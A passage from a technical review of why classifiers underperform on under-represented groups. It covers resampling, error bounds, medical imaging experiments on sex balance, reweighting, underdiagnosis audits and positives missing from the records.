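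If a flexible model has memorised the minority examples, duplicating them should do little, while removing majority examples may help by making a shortcut less useful. Idrissi and colleagues found this pattern when they weakened regularisation. A shortage of data is hard to reconcile with the success of undersampling, because the networks improved after losing most of their training examples. The result also counts against excessive regularisation as the cause, since the networks were only weakly regularised.

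Resampling can also fail because the model lacks useful features or enough distinct examples from a group. This may be the cause if the ranking within the group stays poor whatever the cut-off or the balance of the training data. Duplicating examples adds neither features nor distinct examples, and interpolating between them adds little if the few real positives do not represent the group's other positives.

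## Whether more data from the under-represented group closes the gap

If a classifier under-predicts a minority because it was trained on too few examples from that group, collecting more real examples should help where copying old ones fails, as it did with the English learners' answers in the science tests. But extra data can only remove errors caused by a shortage of data. It does not move the cut-off, make the recorded features more informative or correct wrong labels.

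### How the error depends on the number of minority examples

Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2024), in *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification*, derive upper limits on the error of classifiers trained with balanced class weights. They use the balanced risk, which is the average of the expected losses on the two classes, and compare it with the lowest balanced risk that any classifier of the same type could reach. With n training examples and a share p of positives, the excess is at most of the order

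$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

if one ignores a logarithmic factor and the complexity of the model. The product np is the expected number of positives. Under stronger conditions, which some forms of logistic regression satisfy, the limit falls faster, as 1/(np). Earlier limits were of the order 1/(p√n), which is far more pessimistic when positives are rare.

| Training set | Positives | Earlier limit, 1/(p√n) | General limit, 1/√(np) | Faster limit, 1/(np) |
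|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases, 1% positive | 10 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 cases, 1% positive | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 cases, 0.01% positive | 10 | 32 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

The values omit constants, so they can be compared only within a column. At the same ratio of 99 negatives to each positive, a data set 100 times as large has a general limit 10 times lower and a faster limit 100 times lower. Adding 99,000 negatives and no positives to the small data set would leave both limits unchanged.

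In simulations with logistic regression, the excess risk fell roughly as 1/(np). In one series, positives became rarer as the data grew, from 10% of 100 cases to 1% of 10,000. By this rule the excess should fall tenfold, because the number of positives rises from 10 to 100. Aghbalou and colleagues also studied nearest-neighbour classifiers, where the developer chooses how many neighbours to consult. If 1% of cases are positive, 100 neighbours contain one positive on average. When the expected number of positive neighbours was small, the classifier did little better than guessing.

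These limits cover only the excess error over the best classifier of a given type, not the best classifier's own errors. Unweighted training at a cut-off of 0.5 also leads to a different classifier. With more data, a sufficiently flexible model approaches the most accurate classifier, which can still label far too few cases positive when the classes overlap.

### A theorem about finite data

Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, asks whether any learning algorithm can guarantee similar errors across groups when a perfect classifier exists but the data are finite. The theorem takes a subset of the population and defines disparity as

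$$\varepsilon=\frac{\text{error outside the subset}}{\max(\text{error inside the subset},\,c)}$$

where c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For every algorithm and every sample size n, there is a noise-free population in which the expected disparity is at least 1/4.

To prove this, Than divides everyone outside the subset into at least 2n equal patches and labels each patch by a coin toss. The n training examples reach at most n patches, so at least half remain unseen. The algorithm is wrong half the time on unseen patches, so its average error outside the subset is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The denominator cannot exceed 1, so the ratio is also at least 1/4.

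The proof does not fully support Than's conclusion that finite data make unequal performance unavoidable, in particular because small groups are harder to learn. A disparity of 1 means equal errors, so a lower limit of 1/4 does not rule out equality. The hard patches lie outside the chosen subset, and if that subset is a small group, the hard patches make up most of the population. The construction also depends on n. With 200 patches, 100 examples leave at least half of them unseen, but 2,000 examples from that region would leave fewer than one in 10,000 unseen on average. More data would solve any one of these constructed problems, but nobody could say in advance how much is needed without knowing something about the population.

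Than also argues that strict fairness can require exponentially more data. This conclusion does not follow, because the argument depends on how quickly c shrinks as n grows, and c affects only the measurement of disparity, not the training. Another of Than's theorems, more directly relevant to data collection, shows that if no model of the chosen type can represent a group's pattern, extra data cannot reduce the error on that group below a certain level.

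### Changing the sex ratio in chest X-rays

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks on sets of 48,568 chest X-rays, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images from women. The images came from the NIH collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, labelled for 14 diseases. The male and female sets contained equal numbers of images of each disease, so different base rates cannot explain the results. They measured performance by AUC, which does not depend on a cut-off, so the choice of cut-off cannot explain the results either.

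Networks trained on one sex ranked patients of the other sex less well. When a sex supplied 25% of the training images, its average AUC across diseases was still significantly lower than when it supplied 50%, but raising its share from 50% to 100% made no significant difference. Each sex therefore needed a fair number of its own images, but once it supplied half of the data, adding images of the other sex was about as useful as adding more of its own.

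The total size of the training set stayed fixed, so raising the share of women from 25% to 50% also raised the number of images of women from about 12,100 to 24,300. The experiment cannot show whether women gained from more weight in the loss or from more varied examples. Repeating the 12,100 images until they filled half of the training set would have separated the two effects. AUC also doesn't show the direction of the errors, because a network can rank a group's patients badly and still label the right share of them positive.

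Balancing the training data did not always remove the gap. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 0%, 50% or 100% women, using one image per patient from the NIH data and a second collection, CheXpert. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in the NIH data, the networks did better on men at every ratio, even when trained only on women. In CheXpert, they did better on women at every ratio.

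One popular explanation was anatomical. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that breast tissue can hide or mimic signs of disease even for human radiologists. But anatomy does not easily explain why the gap reversed between two hospital collections, and cropping out the lower two fifths of each image did not close it. Weng and colleagues then trained networks on one collection and tested them on images from the other. Large gaps in pneumothorax detection appeared only on NIH test images, whichever collection had supplied the training data. This suggests that the cause lies in the NIH test cases or their labels, which a better-balanced training set would not fix.

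Treatment may explain part of the gap, because doctors often treat pneumothorax with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray. In both collections, *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that networks were more likely to classify patients as negative if they had no drain, whether or not they had the disease. If a smaller share of one sex's positive images show a drain, the network will miss more of that sex's cases. Extra images would help only if they included enough untreated cases.

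### When a group's share matters

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a rule to predict when a group's share of the training data matters. They varied that share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, keeping the training size fixed, for chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, online comments and coloured handwritten digits. The effects differed widely. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training data included none of them.

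Three common explanations failed to predict which groups would benefit: how rare the group had been in the original training data, how badly the model did on it beforehand, and how imbalanced its classes were. The better predictor was how far apart the groups lay in the network's internal representation among cases with the same label. Alloula and colleagues measure this by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If it is at most ε and only the last layer changes, then for any group a

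$$|\Delta\text{Acc}_a|\le 2\varepsilon+|\Delta\text{Acc}|$$

where the left side is the change in the group's accuracy between two training mixtures and the last term is the change in overall accuracy.

In the digits experiment, the task was to separate odd from even, so colour was irrelevant. Red and green digits had similar representations, and changing their shares had little effect on accuracy. The representations of low and high digits were about twice as far apart, at 0.17, and accuracy on either group dropped sharply as its share fell. The inequality is too loose to explain this contrast, because it would allow a 17-point change even at the distance between red and green, about 0.085. The evidence that distance matters comes mainly from its correlation with sensitivity, which held in all three real data sets.

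Differences in training may explain why this result seems to conflict with the X-ray findings of Larrazabal and colleagues. In the main experiments of Alloula and colleagues, the network had already learned its features from a random sample containing both groups, so only the final layer was trained without women in the "0% women" condition. When they trained whole networks, as Larrazabal and colleagues did, the loss responded up to ten times as strongly to a group's share of the training data. A developer who adapts a large pre-trained model may therefore gain little from balancing the sexes. With two radiology models, each pre-trained on over a million images, balancing by sex or race had little effect, but balancing by type of procedure or camera view raised group accuracy by two to three points.

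English learners' answers fit the same rule, since BERT's representation often set them apart and real examples from the group did help.

### Adding patients from other hospitals

Developers often cannot get more examples from the same population and have to borrow them. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, studied this with intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and measured the change in accuracy for each ethnic group at the original hospital. The average changes, in percentage points, were as follows:

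| Group | Best added source | Median source | Worst source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| White | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| Other | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |

At one hospital, every added data source raised accuracy for Black and White patients, but nearly all of the sources lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". Adding more patients from the same hospital usually helped. Three measures did not predict the gain: the change in a group's share of the data, the number of its members added, and a score of how closely the new patients resembled the old ones.

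The quantity that did track the gain was the mean discrepancy, the absolute difference between the share of a group that the model labels positive and the share that is positive. In the terms of the underestimation score, for a group with base rate p,

$$\text{discrepancy}=p\,|\mathrm{US}-1|=\frac{|FP-FN|}{N}$$

where N is the size of the group. If a group has a base rate of 10% and a score of 0.6, the discrepancy is four points and accuracy cannot exceed 96%. Tan and colleagues suggest that sources help when they pull the model's predicted rate for a group towards the group's actual rate, and harm when their outcome rates pull it away. A hospital with many Black patients can therefore make predictions for Black patients worse if its death rate is very different.

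The correlation is partly built in, because the error rate is (FP + FN)/N and the discrepancy uses the same two counts. A developer also needs labelled cases from the group at the target hospital to apply the rule. At the hospital where most sources harmed "Other" patients, these patients made up 5% of the records, or about 21 of 400 test patients, so one changed prediction moves their accuracy in a single test by almost five points. Averaging over five test splits reduces this noise, but picking the best and worst sources still exaggerates the range.

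Tan and colleagues recommend combining a well-chosen source with recalibration. Recalibrating raised the best-case gain for "Other" patients from 6.1 to 8.7 points, but with the worst source it increased their loss from 3.4 to 13.0 points. The recalibration used only 200 cases, which would have included very few patients from the smaller groups.

### Correcting a group's share with few examples

If no new data are available, a developer can weight a group up to the share it will have where the classifier is used. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, show why full correction can be too much. They assume that each group looks the same in training and in use, and that only the proportions differ. If the group is a share π of the training data and τ of the target population, the weight that minimises their limit on the error is

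$$\lambda^*=(1-\gamma)\,\tau+\gamma\,\pi$$

The fraction γ lies between 0 and 1. It is larger when the group has few examples, because weighting a few cases heavily makes the model noisy. It is also larger when the groups' patterns are similar, because there is less to correct.

In a simulation, the minority group was 10% of 2,000 training examples but half of the target population. Fully correcting for this gives each of the 200 minority examples nine times the weight of a majority example, which makes a weighted average about as noisy as an equal-weight average over 720 examples. Log loss was lowest, at 0.542, when the minority group had about 30% of the total weight, compared with 0.556 for full correction and 0.551 for no correction. This advantage was small compared with the variation between runs, which was about 0.04.

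The danger of full correction was clearer in the Adult records when only five of the 500 training examples (1%) were women. On a population that was half female, accuracy was 82.1% without correction, 82.3% with partial correction and 81.3% with full correction. Full correction also more than tripled the spread between runs compared with no correction. Reweighting five women's records could not supply the information in 250, but collecting more women's records would shrink γ towards zero and make full correction safe.

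Asiaee and Aryan also argue that developers should correct the group shares before they judge a fairness constraint. In another test on Adult, where women made up 5% of the 1,000 examples, they required equal predicted positive rates for men and women. This seemed to raise accuracy from 74.8% to 76.2%, but correcting the shares without the constraint gave 77.5%, so the constraint lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. The apparent benefit came from comparing it with a model trained for the wrong population.

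The reasoning is sound, but these figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect. With equal numbers of men and women, about 79% of people in the Adult data would have low incomes, so a classifier that labelled nobody positive would be about 79% accurate. It would beat all three models and satisfy the constraint exactly. The same problem affects their main estimate, that requiring equal rates lowers accuracy by 4.6 points, from 83.1% to 78.5%. Labelling nobody positive would lower it by only about four points.

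### Under-diagnosis in trained systems

Audits compare the errors of finished classifiers across groups. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined three large collections of chest X-rays and a fourth that combined several sources. They found that under-diagnosis, where a classifier labels someone with a disease as healthy, was more common in patients whom the health system had historically under-served. They were concerned with women, Black patients and patients of low socioeconomic status.

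Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) that three differences between groups could produce this pattern. The groups differ in make-up, such as age, and in how common each disease is. Doctors may also have missed disease more often in some groups, which would put wrong labels in the data. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that the differences in make-up and prevalence alone would make error rates unequal under a single cut-off.

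This is infra-marginality again, and its effect can be large. Suppose a model's probabilities are perfect and the ill and healthy classes are two standard deviations apart. A cut-off of 0.5 then misses 16% of the ill in an old group where half are ill, but 33% in a young group where a quarter are. Adding young patients to the training set would not change that gap, because the probabilities are already perfect.

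A 2025 audit, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, found such gaps in a model trained on images and text. On MIMIC, a large hospital collection, under-diagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points. Neither group was rare, as each had more than 25,000 images. Groups with more under-diagnosis generally had less over-diagnosis, where the model reports disease in a healthy patient.

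A single cut-off would produce that inverse pattern if base rates differed. Missed diagnoses in the training labels would also produce it, by lowering the predicted risk for everyone in a group. Weaker features can have the same effect. Among the loan applicants, for example, thin credit histories more than halved recall and slightly lowered the false positive rate, from 6.1% to 5.5%. Error rates alone therefore show that a group's disease goes undetected, but not why. An audit would also need the group's average predicted probability, its AUC and a set of independently checked labels.

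Label errors are a concern in many X-ray collections because software extracts the labels from radiologists' reports. Weng and colleagues cite evidence that this software can label a report of "no change from previous" as "no finding". Test performance rose considerably when they chose a positive recording for each patient who had one, instead of a random recording. They read this as a sign that many "no finding" labels are wrong.

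Missing tests can have the same effect. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) describes the common practice of recording untested patients as negative, and warns that models may then underestimate risk in groups that doctors test less. Suppose 20% of the patients in each of two groups, A and B, are ill, and doctors test 90% of A but 60% of B, regardless of symptoms. The records will show 18% positive in A and 12% in B. A model that reproduces B's recorded rate has an underestimation score of 1.0 when compared with the records, but 0.6 when compared with the true rate. Adding twice as many patients from B, tested at the same rate, would only make the model's estimate of the 12% more precise.

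Training examples from the other group can sometimes offset such errors. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers relabelled 25% of one group's positives as negative, then tested the models on correct labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly when a network could not easily tell the groups apart, because it applied the correct pattern from the other group to both. The more separable the groups were, the worse the models performed on the mislabelled group. In experiments by Alloula and colleagues, separable groups also benefited most from their own data, so the case for collecting more examples is strongest for the groups that wrong labels harm most.

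### Positives that never reach the records

Localised minority imbalance is a related problem in which positives with certain features are missing from the data altogether. *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance* gives the example of small firms that vanish from the records when they go bankrupt, while small firms that survive stay visible. Write π₁(x) for the chance that a positive with features x enters the data, and π₀(x) for the same chance for a negative. Bayes' theorem then gives

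$$\text{log-odds in the records}=\text{true log-odds}+\gamma(x),\qquad \gamma(x)=\ln\frac{\pi_1(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

(This γ is unrelated to the fraction in the formula for group shares.) If γ is the same for every x, the data have ordinary class imbalance, which a single weight on the positives can undo, but no single weight can correct the imbalance if γ varies with x.

Suppose 20% of both large and small firms go bankrupt. The records include every surviving firm, 90% of the large bankrupt firms and 30% of the small ones:

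| | Large firms | Small firms |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of bankruptcy | 20% | 20% |
| Shift in log-odds, γ | −0.11 | −1.20 |
| Probability in the records | 18.4% | 7.0% |
| After a weight of 3.33 on bankruptcies | 42.9% | 20% |

The weight that corrects the predicted risk for small firms more than doubles it for large ones. Separate weights would work, but only if the developer knew how many bankruptcies were missing from each group's data.

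That number can't be estimated from the data. A recorded failure rate of 7% among small firms could mean that 20% fail and 35% of those failures are recorded, or that 7% fail and every failure is recorded. A hold-out test drawn from the same records has the same gaps, so a model that predicts 7% for small firms will look well calibrated even if the true rate is 20%.

*Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance* demonstrates this by deleting 95% of the positives from nearly balanced data sets, at a higher rate in some feature ranges than in others, and testing on data with no deletions. Models trained on the reduced data without correction scored higher than models trained on the full data where few positives had been deleted, but much lower where many had been deleted, and lower overall. When the test data also had positives deleted, the results favoured models that had fitted the pattern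 of deletions.

The paper's remedy divides the feature space into regions, trains one classifier on each region's negatives together with all the recorded positives, and averages the classifiers. It had the best overall scores on undamaged test data, although standard methods did better when the deletions were uniform. Whether it works by finding the regions with missing positives is less certain, because it performed about as well when a random ordering of the cases replaced the scores that guide the division. All the deletions were simulated, and it is unknown how often real data have this problem, because it can't be detected from the records.

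Detecting it requires information from outside the records, such as a follow-up of cases chosen without regard to their outcome. If researchers traced 500 small firms from their founding, they would expect about 100 bankruptcies if the true rate were 20%, and about 35 if it were 7%. Adding more firms from the original archive would only make the 7% estimate more precise.
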